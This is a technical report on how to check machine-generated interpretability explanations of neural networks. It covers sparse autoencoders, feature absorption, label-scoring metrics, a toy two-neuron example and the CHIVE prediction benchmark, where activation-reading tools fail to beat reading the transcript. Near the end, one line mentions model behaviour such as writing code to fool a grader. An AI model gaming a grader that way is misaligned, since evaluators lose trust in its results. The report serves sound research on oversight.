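# Checking machine-generated explanations of neural networks without trusting their features

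## Mechanistic claims, the units they are stated in, and how machines produce them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by describing the computation inside it. Such explanations are needed because developers design only the training procedure, which uses data to produce an algorithm that nobody wrote down. For years researchers worked out the explanations by hand, one neuron or small behaviour at a time. Language models now do a growing part of this work and can describe millions of network parts with little human effort. But researchers have not settled which parts a network has, and an accurate description of a badly chosen part can still mislead people who rely on it.

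A trained neural network is hard to explain because it is complex, not because its workings are hidden. A researcher can record every number in it at every step of its computation. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that complexity, rather than opacity, is also the obstacle to a theory of how networks learn.

### The parts of a transformer

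Most of the networks in this report are transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and outputs a score for every token that could come next. Its *parameters*, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts; after training they stay the same for every input. Its *activations* are the intermediate numbers it computes from each input, so they change with the input.

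The computation passes through a stack of *layers*. At each token position the network holds a list of $d$ numbers, the residual stream, and each layer reads that list and adds something to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, layer $\ell$ computes

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

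Each step is an addition, so the final state is the input plus what each layer added, and a researcher can examine any one contribution separately.

The term $\mathrm{Attn}$ is the combined output of several parallel *attention heads*. A head moves information between positions. At each position, it gives every token so far a weight, with the weights summing to one, and writes a weighted mixture of what it reads from those tokens. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to $d$ numbers. The numbers in the middle are the *neurons*.

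### What a mechanistic claim looks like

A mechanistic claim states which internal parts of a network produce a behaviour, and how. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives a well-studied example in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The researchers gave the model unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which should end in "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences of this type, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

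Their explanation involves 26 heads in seven classes. In the last step, three "Name Mover Heads" (heads 6 and 9 in layer 9, and head 0 in layer 10, counting from zero) attend from the end of the sentence to the earlier names and copy the name they attend to into the output. Heads in earlier layers detect that "John" occurs twice and steer the Name Movers' attention away from it, so the Name Movers copy "Mary".

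This claim is specific enough to test, and Wang and colleagues tested it. They replaced each head's direct contribution to the output with the contribution it makes on a sentence containing three unrelated names. For these three heads, the swap sharply cut the model's preference for "Mary". To test the copying on its own, they took the network's state at a name, passed it through the head's weights as though the head attended only to that name, and looked at which output tokens the result favoured. For each of the three heads, the same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

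Later work supports the claim but suggests that its wording is too narrow. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) classifies heads from their weights and also labels all three as name copiers. In the larger GPT-2 Medium, though, the same method gives that label to heads that other researchers had identified because they copy *colours* in a different task. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduced the name circuit in that larger model and concludes that part of it is a general procedure for copying from a list of options. "Copies names" therefore describes the heads accurately on these sentences but is a poor guide to what they do elsewhere.

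An error of that sort is in the description of a head, and a better experiment can improve the description while the head stays the same. Errors about the parts themselves are harder to repair, and Wang and colleagues' account shows where they could enter. Their circuit consists of attention heads because the architecture comes divided into heads. They left the MLPs alone, although the model cannot do the task when every MLP after the first layer is knocked out.

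### Units, and the assumption behind each

A *unit* is any internal part that a claim treats as basic, and a *decomposition* is a way of dividing a network's activations or parameters into units. Several kinds of decomposition are in use, and each relies on a working assumption about how networks are organised.

| Unit | What it is | Working assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One number in the middle of an MLP | The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so single neurons carry meaning |
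| Attention head | One of the parallel readers in an attention layer | The architecture's own divisions match the division of labour |
| Direction | A fixed pattern across many neurons or stream entries | A concept corresponds to a direction, and the activation's projection onto it measures the concept's strength |
| SAE latent | One entry in a learned dictionary of directions | Every activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list |
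| Circuit component | Any of the units above, taken with its connections to others | A small connected part of the network carries the behaviour |
| Parameter component | One of several pieces that add up to the weights | The mechanism lies in the weights, and few pieces matter on any one input |

Neurons were the natural first choice of unit, but they proved disappointing because many are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, reports that attention heads have the same problem. Interventions on whole layers suggest that layers are too coarse a unit.

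### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) developed the idea in networks small enough to examine completely.

A case with two neurons and three features is enough to see how it works. Place three directions in the plane at equal angles:

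$$v_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad v_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad v_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

If only the first feature is present, the activation is $v_1$. Projecting it onto the three directions gives $1$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. A nonlinear function then sets the negative numbers to zero, which gives the correct answer, $1, 0, 0$. If the first two features are present, the same procedure gives $\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0$, which identifies the right features but at half strength. If all three are present, the directions cancel, and the activation is the same as when no feature is present.

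The scheme works if features are sparse, meaning rare enough that few of them coincide, and if the network can tolerate some interference. Individual neurons are a poor guide to the features, because the first neuron changes with all three features and the second with two of them. Labelling the neurons one at a time would give correct labels, but each would be for a mixture of features.

It is less clear how far real networks follow this pattern. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes superposition as likely to carry over to real networks, but its findings on geometry and learning as much more uncertain. Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, since other work has produced them in networks with enough neurons for every feature.

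### Sparse autoencoders

If features are overlapping directions, the task is to find the directions. The standard tool is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the one they want to explain. It takes an activation $h$ with $d$ numbers and computes a much longer list $z$, often four to eight times as long or more. From $z$ it then rebuilds the activation:

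$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{in}} h + b_{\mathrm{in}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{out}}\, z,$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that sets most entries to zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The left term penalises an inaccurate copy of the activation. The right term penalises the total size of the entries of $z$, which pushes most of them to zero. Each entry of $z$ is a *latent*, and the matching column of $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ is its direction. In a good run, an activation that looked like noise across thousands of neurons becomes a short list of perhaps thirty latents and their strengths. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest entries.

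That formula doesn't include what the network does with $h$ afterwards. It rewards short, accurate lists of active latents, and researchers hope the shortest lists will use the same features as the network, but they may not. Suppose one latent stands for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". Both should fire on the token "short", which puts two entries on the list. Training can remove one by adding the S-direction to the "short" latent and leaving the general latent inactive. This happens in practice, and researchers call it *feature absorption*. The general latent then looks like a detector of initial S but has hidden exceptions such as "short".

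### Why researchers disagree about the right units

Barez and colleagues report that many SAE latents are much less mixed than neurons and that some influence behaviour when researchers manipulate them. The dispute is over whether these latents are the network's units or one convenient description among several.

The strongest evidence for the modest reading is that the latents SAEs find vary with choices that have nothing to do with the network. Two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their latents, though the frequent and clear ones tend to recur. The training text and the size of the dictionary also matter. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs trained on general text lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical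 Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the directions of other SAEs and found that latents from a large dictionary often break down into combinations of latents from a smaller one. They also show that small dictionaries are incomplete. They recommend that researchers either look for other ways to find the true units or pick whatever size suits the task.

There is a mathematical reason to expect this. If a network's activations are sparse sums from some true dictionary, a learner can provably recover that dictionary when its directions are close to perpendicular. When the directions overlap heavily, different combinations can produce the same activation, just as activating all three features in the plane gave the same result as activating none. Barez and colleagues think heavy overlap is probably unavoidable in large language models.

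Other researchers doubt that every feature is a single direction in activation space, since some may be curves or surfaces. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) proposes instead to divide a network by the regions of activation space in which it behaves as one linear function. Sharkey and colleagues object more fundamentally that mechanisms act on activations but are implemented by parameters, so a dictionary of activations doesn't describe the mechanism itself. This objection is the motive for parameter components. The field also lacks a satisfactory formal definition of a feature, so every explanation depends on a *feature ontology*, an assumed list or type of units, chosen before any evidence comes in.

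### Explanation by machine, in three stages

Automated systems make that choice at the start and then build on it. In outline:

1. A method splits the network into units. Usually this means training SAEs on its activations.
2. A language model labels each unit. It reads passages on which the unit fires strongly and proposes a description, such as "fires on Python code that reads or writes files". A second model, given only the label, predicts where the unit will fire on new text, and the correlation between prediction and fact is the label's score.
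3. An agent, meaning a language model that plans and runs its own experiments, combines the labelled units into a story about a behaviour, much as Wang and colleagues did by hand. Their sorting of heads into roles now serves as reference material for judging such agents, for instance in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026).

Suppose the absorbed latent goes through this pipeline, and the test for its label uses 200 words, of which 100 begin with S, including five instances of "short". The latent fires on the other 95 S-words. The labelling model proposes "words beginning with S", which predicts firing on all 100. With each word counted as a yes or a no, the correlation between predicted and actual firing is about 0.95, and nobody would reject a label with that score. The agent then reports that the network tracks initial S through this latent, and that switching the latent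 off would remove the information. Both claims are false for "short", because the information is in another latent. That latent is labelled "the word *short*", which gives the agent no reason to look there.

Every step after the split worked correctly. The label describes the latent well, and the agent reasoned soundly from the labels. A low score would not have helped much, because in the pipeline that Barez and colleagues describe, it leads to another attempt at the label but leaves the dictionary unchanged. Sharkey and colleagues describe human reverse engineering as a cycle in which researchers are supposed to respond to a failed prediction by revising either the description or the decomposition.

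Absorption is also a fairly mild case, because the latent is still close to something sensible. Sharkey and colleagues cite older findings that people can give plausible explanations for arbitrarily chosen directions. In one study of the language model BERT, annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. If so much of the meaning can come from the examples and the reader, a convincing label is weak evidence that the unit it describes is real. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that fully automating current methods would not produce satisfactory explanations.

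Scale makes this problem worse. A human researcher who distrusts one unit can drop it, but every label in an automated run depends on the same dictionary and the habits of the same labelling model. Barez and colleagues suggest that experts review a random sample of machine explanations, perhaps 5%. One SAE for OpenAI's GPT-4 had 16 million latents, so a 5% sample would be 800,000 labels. Reviewing those labels still wouldn't check how the SAE divides the model's activations into latents.

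Whether anyone can rely on explanations produced this way depends on whether a check can detect wrong units as well as wrong descriptions of them, and whether researchers can apply that check as fast as machines produce the claims.

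## What makes a check independent of the units

A check can reveal badly chosen units only if its result does not depend on the units being well chosen. It is hard to see where a check relies on the units in a large model, so it helps to start with a network small enough to work out by hand.

### A network with two neurons

The network reads two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and outputs the same two numbers. Between input and output it has two neurons:

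$$h_1 = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

The output layer recovers the inputs, because $(h_1+h_2)/\sqrt2 = x_1$ and $(h_2-h_1)/\sqrt2 = x_2$.

Decomposition A divides the hidden layer into two directions, $a_1 = (1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $a_2 = (-1,1)/\sqrt2$. Projecting the activation onto $a_1$ gives $x_1$, and projecting it onto $a_2$ gives $x_2$. Decomposition B uses the neurons, each of which mixes both inputs. Both decompositions rebuild the hidden layer exactly, so both recover the output exactly.

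The same thing happens in networks of any size. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that remixing an autoencoder's latents in any invertible way, and undoing the remixing in the decoder, gives exactly the same reconstruction error. An SAE's sparsity penalty narrows the choice, but several sparse solutions can still do about equally well, so an accurate reconstruction is no reason to prefer A to B.

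### The parts of a check

Suppose a researcher makes the *claim* that $h_1$ carries $x_1$. To test it, they derive the *prediction* that replacing $h_1$ with its value from a run on another input should change the first output to that input's $x_1$ and leave the second output unchanged. If the original input is $(3,1)$ and the other is $(5,1)$, the predicted output is $(5,1)$.

The *measured quantity* is the output after the swap. The swap raises $h_1$ from $\sqrt2$ to $2\sqrt2$ and leaves $h_2$ at $2\sqrt2$, so the output is $(4,0)$. The *baseline* is $(3,1)$, the prediction of someone who knows nothing about $h_1$ and assumes that the swap has no effect. The claim's prediction and the baseline both miss each output by 1. The *verdict* is that the claim is false and, on this test, predicts no better than the baseline.

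A check is independent of the units to the extent that a researcher can state the measured quantity and the baseline without referring to the units. The swap does well by this standard, because someone who had never heard of A or B could set the hidden layer to $(2\sqrt2, 2\sqrt2)$ and would also get $(4,0)$. The units affected only the choice of experiment. The correlation between $h_1$ and the label "$x_1$" does depend on the units, because nobody can compute it until someone has picked $h_1$.

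*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) similarly divides an interpretability method into a distribution of questions, a class of allowed explanations, and a measure of how far an explanation's answers are from the network's. A method usually depends on the units through its class of explanations. A search for the best label on $h_1$ can't return "use $a_1$ instead", because that answer isn't in the class.

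The paper also describes a fault that more data cannot fix, which is measuring something other than what the claim is about. The usual example is a researcher who shows that a concept can be read from a network's activations and reports that the network computes with it. To find out how common such gaps are, Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers. Readers could take the wording of roughly half of the claims to assert more than the evidence supports. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings, since verbs like "encodes" may be convention.

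### Scoring labels

Label scoring depends on the units more than any other common check. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, showed that the scoring methods of 19 studies are versions of one calculation, which they call NeuronEval. For a unit $k$ and a label $t$, $a_k$ lists the unit's activation on every input in a test set, and $c_t$ lists how well the label applies to each input. The score $s_M(a_k, c_t)$ measures the agreement between the two lists. The studies differ in the agreement measure $M$, the test set, whether they score whole inputs or smaller pieces such as tokens, and who or what supplies $c_t$ (people, labelled data, or a model).

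Some measures give wrong labels perfect scores. If a neuron is shown six pictures (dog, cat, dog, bear, monkey, flamingo) and fires on the first three, its correct label is "pet". A common procedure is to show people the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and ask whether the label fits them. This measures only recall, the share of the unit's firings that the label covers. "Animal" also covers all three, so both labels get a perfect score. Precision, the share of inputs matching the label that make the unit fire, gives perfect scores to "dog" and "cat". Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of inputs that match the label and make the unit fire by the number that do either. Only "pet" scores 1, against 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

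Oikarinen and colleagues ran two tests on the measures used to score neuron labels. They took the correct label for a neuron and either removed half of its positive cases at random or added random ones until the number doubled. A sound measure should give a lower score after either change. Of 18 measures, only five reliably did: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, and two that combine precision with recall (F1 and AUPRC). Most failures occurred on rare concepts, which is a problem for scoring SAE latents because training pushes them to fire rarely. Even Pearson correlation failed when the test set was half top-activating examples and half random ones, a shortcut used in influential early work on labelling language-model neurons.

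There are also results on how large the test set must be. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat labelling as machine learning run backwards, with a search for the concept that fits a neuron in place of a search for the network that fits a concept. If the measure is plain accuracy, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the chosen label falls short of the best of $|C|$ candidates by at most

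$$2\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

on $n$ test inputs. For 10,000 inputs, 1,000 candidate labels and 95% confidence, that is about 0.05. Accuracy converged fastest in their simulations, but it is also one of the measures that failed both of the label tests. If a neuron fires on one input in a thousand, a label that never applies is right 99.9% of the time.

Better measures and larger test sets make the label more trustworthy, but not the unit it describes. NeuronEval accepts as a unit any function that turns an input into a single number. In the toy network, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are uncorrelated and vary equally, the label "$x_1$" has a correlation of about 0.71 with $h_1$, while "$x_1$ minus $x_2$" has a correlation of 1. Label scoring therefore detects the false label, but "$x_1$" on the direction $a_1$ also scores 1. Every other direction in the plane carries some weighted sum of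 the inputs, for which a perfect label exists, so infinitely many decompositions get perfect scores.

This kind of label scoring also covers only what makes a unit fire. If the output layer ignored $h_1$ completely, the label's score would not change. Oikarinen and colleagues say this may be their framework's most significant limitation. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, sets different standards of evidence for different claims. The best evidence it lists for a latent's description is success on hard counterexamples and on telling the latent apart from similar ones. Even moderate support for a claim about the latent's role in a mechanism requires an intervention that has the predicted effect on behaviour.

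Researchers still use label scores to evaluate explanations, as in *NeuronScope* (2026), where several language-model agents explain polysemantic neurons. These scores are reasonable for choosing between two labels. But Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that the unit is itself a hypothesis, which researchers should test with evidence from other levels. They cite a study of the prefrontal cortex in which researchers excluded the neurons that responded selectively to a task and could still decode the task's variables from the rest. A high label score on one of the selective neurons would not have shown that the other neurons also carried this information.

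### Three faults an explanation can have

The label "$h_1$ carries $x_1$" is false, but the unit is usable and a better label fixes the problem. An explanation can also be true but use needlessly complicated units. For example, $h_1$ carries the difference of the inputs and $h_2$ their sum, each divided by $\sqrt2$. This description predicts the result of the swap exactly, since raising $h_1$ by $\sqrt2$ adds 1 to the first output and subtracts 1 from the second, which gives $(4,0)$. But to follow $x_1$ through the network, a reader has to track two neurons and a cancellation, instead of the one direction in decomposition A. An explanation can also leave out part of the computation. "Direction $a_1$ carries $x_1$ to the first output" is true and uses the simpler units, but it omits everything that happens to $x_2$.

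*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) provides general terms for describing such faults. To work out which of two competing explanations of a network a researcher should prefer, Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on four traditions in the philosophy of science: Bayesian reasoning, Thomas Kuhn's criteria for choosing theories, David Deutsch's demand that explanations be hard to vary, and the older view that explanations should appeal to general laws. From these they compile a list of *explanatory virtues*, properties that they think make an explanation more likely to be true.

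*Accuracy* is the probability that an explanation gives to the data its author had, and *fruitfulness* is the probability it gives to data that arrived later. A false label should do badly on at least one of them. Needless complication counts against *simplicity*, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi split into the number of entities an explanation posits, the number of bits needed to state it, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can disagree. A and B have two units each, so they tie on the number of entities, and only a finer measure can separate them.

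A check needs to reward simplicity as well as correctness. For example, the "straightforward explanation" of a network is a record of every arithmetic step it performs on an input. This record is accurate, causal and complete, so any check that rewards only correctness would rate it highly, even though it compresses nothing.

For omissions, Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on the completeness criterion from Wang and colleagues' work on the name circuit. Let $F$ measure performance, $M$ be the whole model and $C$ the explained part. Then for every set $K$ of components in $C$, the gap

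$$\lvert F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \rvert$$

should be small. In the toy network, removing $a_1$ from the one-direction explanation leaves nothing, so the output is $(0,0)$. Removing it from the whole network leaves $(0, x_2)$, and the gap exposes the missing part.

The weakest point in the framework is the link between simplicity and truth. Feature absorption is a counterexample of sorts, because it shortens an SAE's list of active latents but misleads readers about where the network stores the information. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves say the right measure of simplicity for interpretability is an open question. It seems safer to use simplicity to choose between explanations that have already passed an intervention test than to treat it as evidence by itself.

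### What each check detects, and on which inputs

Counting bits requires a code, and a crude one is enough here. For each input, it uses a 2-bit mask to mark which of the two units are non-zero, then 8 bits for each non-zero value. For the input $(3,0)$, decomposition A has one active unit and takes $2+8=10$ bits. Both neurons are active, so B takes $2+16=18$. For $(3,1)$, both decompositions take 18.

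The table shows the results of applying four checks to four explanations. Each input has exactly one non-zero entry, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equally likely to be that entry, and its values are spread evenly around zero.

| Explanation | Label's correlation with its unit | Swapping one unit's value | Running only the named units | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ carries $x_1$, $h_2$ carries $x_2$ | 0.71 | Prediction fails | Exact output | 18 |
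| $h_1$ carries the difference, $h_2$ the sum | 1 | Prediction holds | Exact output | 18 |
| $a_1$ carries $x_1$ (nothing on $x_2$) | 1 | Prediction holds | $x_2$ lost | 10, if the code also pays for $x_2$ |
| $a_1$ carries $x_1$, $a_2$ carries $x_2$ | 1 | Prediction holds | Exact output | 10 |

Running only the named units doesn't test the labels, because the neurons produce the same output whatever they are called. The swap and the label score detect the false labels but pass the needlessly complicated account, because it is true. Only the bit count penalizes the unnecessary complexity. The bit count doesn't detect false labels, though, and it favors explanations that omit things unless it includes bits for what they leave out.

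The results also depend on the inputs, even when the network stays the same. If a share $p$ of the inputs has one non-zero entry and the rest have two unrelated ones, A takes $18-8p$ bits on average and B takes 18. A therefore takes 10.8 bits at $p=0.9$, but 18 at $p=0$, the same as B. If the two entries are always equal, $h_1$ is always zero, so B takes 10 bits and A takes 18.

Other checks are just as sensitive to the test data. On a test set where $x_2$ is always zero, $h_1$ equals $x_1/\sqrt2$, so the false label "$x_1$" gets a perfect correlation. The explanation that omits $x_2$ also reproduces every output. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, both are accurate on these data but will be unfruitful once $x_2$ varies. The swap still shows that the label is false. Moving $h_1$ from a run on $(5,0)$ into a run on $(3,0)$ gives $(4,-1)$, whereas it would give $(5,0)$ if the label were true.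 The swap works because it creates a combination of $h_1$ and $h_2$ that no input in the set produces.

Joshi and colleagues describe the same limit for real concepts. If sentiment and topic always change together in the training data, a method that learns from those changes will not recover them as separate variables. So if one decomposition of a language model beats another on one set of text, the ranking may reverse on text where the same concepts occur in other combinations.

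## Predicting what the model does on inputs not yet tried

Comparing a prediction with the output after the swap exposed a false label in the toy network. The same comparison works without changing anything inside a network. A tester changes the input, asks someone who has read the explanation to predict what the model will do, and then runs the model to check. This measures the model's behaviour, so the tester does not need to assume anything about what the units represent.

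### Counterfactual simulatability and uplift

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) calls this property *counterfactual simulatability*. A reader sees an input $x$, the model's output and an explanation $e$, and forms a mental model $h_e$ that assigns other inputs an expected output, or $\bot$ where the explanation gives no guidance. A good explanation is precise, meaning the reader's expectations match the model's behaviour, and general, meaning they cover inputs other than $x$.

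*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives a simple example. A model says that dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would then expect the model to say that starfish swim too. If it doesn't, the explanation was bad, even though the answer about dolphins was correct. Open-ended outputs are harder to predict. If the explanation is "the summary should include the key event", a reader can infer that a summary of an article on the 2024 Olympics will mention the opening ceremony, but not the summary's wording. Tests on free text therefore usually check predictions about a property of the output.

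Precision alone can flatter an explanation, because a reader may have guessed right without it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore runs the predictor $P$ twice on each altered input $x'$, first with only the original input $x$ and answer $y$, then with the explanation as well. *Uplift* is the difference in accuracy:

$$U = \Pr[P(x,y,e,x') = M(x')] - \Pr[P(x,y,x') = M(x')],$$

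where $M(x')$ is what the model really does. If a predictor is right 80% of the time with an explanation and 78% without it, the uplift is 2 points. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) takes the same two-phase design from earlier studies and runs it with both people and language models as predictors.

What the predictor sees in the first phase largely decides the result. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, state this as a bound. Let $D$ be examples of the model's behaviour, $V$ the model's own account of its reasons, $W$ the output of an interpretability tool, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's answer to it. For the best possible predictors,

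$$0 \le \mathrm{Acc}^\star(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}^\star(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}.$$

The term $I$ is the information the tool adds about the answer beyond everything else the predictor has. If $I$ is 0.02 nats (about 0.03 bits), the tool can add at most 10 points. A tool that only repeats what the model would output if questioned adds nothing, however accurate it is. The lower bound of zero holds only for ideal predictors, and a real predictor can do worse with the tool than without it.

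### How CHIVE produces its test questions

Until recently most tests of this kind planted a cue in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and asked whether the cue mattered. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, wanted behaviours that nobody had planted. In August 2026 they published CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated pipeline with four steps:

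1. **Sample.** The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. One evaluation run used 4,714 prompts, mostly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and rates how unexpected they are on a scale of 1 to 5. Behaviours that score at least 3 and appear in at least 30% of answers go forward. The screener also writes a yes/no question that detects the behaviour in a single answer, and this question stays fixed from then on.
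3. **Investigate.** An agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. Each one edits the prompt, collects a fresh batch of answers, and has a separate model apply the yes/no question to them.
4. **Verify.** A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the evaluation data keeps investigations that average at least 8 out of 10 over five readings.

In one investigation, Google's Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a script containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma claimed a range of 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigating agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 answers. With `upper` and `lower`, it appeared in about 57% of answers. Removing all the surrounding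 code made no real difference, which ruled out the rest of the script as the cause. The agent concluded that Gemma had relied on the range suggested by the parameter names instead of the arithmetic.

Karvonen and colleagues find many of these explanations compelling but don't treat them as correct. Opus 4.6 does the screening, investigating and judging, so the judge is not fully independent. They base their test questions only on the measured effect of each edit. Each question is a claim that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the edit changed the rate by 50 points or more and false if it changed it by 15 or less, and they discard cases in between. The false claims are hard to spot because they come from edits that the agent thought worth trying. They then filter out vague mechanisms, edits that change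 several things at once and effects that a second agent could not reproduce, which cuts the claims for Gemma from 4,433 to 1,294.

An investigation at the quality used for evaluation costs about $1.90 in model fees, and a cheaper version used for training data costs about $0.90. The researchers ran 28,330 of the cheaper investigations. At that price, testing by prediction can keep up with automated explanation, at least for behaviours that show up in ordinary prompts.

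### Three tools against a transcript

In the main test, the predictor is an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. It receives a transcript and one claim about an edit, and outputs the probability that the claim is true. The baseline predictor gets nothing else. The others can also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read the model's activations:

- An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The agent picks a stretch of the transcript and asks a question.
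- A *natural-language autoencoder* (NLA) describes an activation in words, by a method that a later section explains. The agent picks up to 32 token positions per call.
- An SAE returns the 15 most active latents at each of up to 32 positions, with machine-written labels.

The agent's calls are all read-only, because if it could edit the prompt or the activations, it would be running the experiment, or something close to it, instead of predicting the result.

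The scores below are AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. Each column gives the scores for one of three predictor models, which all rated the same claims about Gemma.

| Predictor sees | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
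| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool beat reading the transcript. Across different numbers of calls and positions for Opus, the differences from the baseline ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95% interval included zero. The result also held for a smaller target model (Qwen3-8B), for the unfiltered claims, and for a model that wrote out its reasoning. Another Claude model optimised the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, but this produced no improvement. Gemini did much worse with the NLA than without it, so these tools can mislead a capable reader.

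### Why the tools did not help

The agents did use the tools' output, and sometimes it helped. In one case, Gemma wrongly described a code fragment left behind by a decompiler as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. An agent had to estimate the probability that the mistake would persist with the surrounding code removed. From the transcript alone, it estimated 0.25. The NLA's descriptions were all about compiler optimisation, with no mention of decompilers, which suggested a memorised association. The agent raised its estimate to 0.72, and the mistake did persist.

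In another case Gemma made up a request for the Twitch channel "xqc", a name it had copied from a default value elsewhere in the prompt. The NLA described famous streamers, and xqc is one. The agent wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

Karvonen and colleagues think the main problem is that the NLA outputs mention the edited feature and the behaviour but almost never the connection between them. For 479 claims whose edit did change the behaviour, a model checked the outputs for any statement that the feature caused the behaviour and found one for three claims. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUROC by just 0.001. The NLA also made the agent more likely to predict that edits would have no effect. Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on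 false ones.

There may be a simpler explanation for activation oracles too. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the oracles often give answers too vague to be false, and that they invent details when pressed to be specific. Many apparent successes come from paraphrasing text near the activation, which the transcript already contains.

The SAE's score doesn't establish that SAE latents are poor units, because the fault could lie in the dictionary, the labels, the agent's choice of positions, or activations as a source of causal information. Activation oracles and NLAs use no dictionary and did no better, so a badly chosen dictionary is unlikely to be the only cause. Which faults the test can detect also depends on the edits. The "words beginning with S" latent from earlier would mislead a predictor only on an edit whose effect depended on the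 word "short". A true account in needlessly awkward units, such as the sum and difference in the toy network, would get full marks with any predictor able to do the arithmetic.

The researchers caution that they use "explanation" to mean a claim about behaviour that prompt edits can test, not an account of internal computation, and that most of the behaviours are simple mistakes or odd choices in a story. In the summary published alongside the paper, Karvonen and colleagues point out that Anthropic uses such tools on more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, which may have clearer internal representations. Anthropic's reports also often include claims about what a model believed, with no edit to test them. The researchers still conclude that causal claims based on these tools should count only as "suggestive evidence".

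Some researchers defend the tools as a source of hypotheses that experiments can test, but here too, a comparison with a reader who had no tool removes most of the apparent benefit. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, and described each behaviour, without its cause, to two Claude models that predate the NLA work. In every case, the published cause was among the model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

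### Training a model to predict itself

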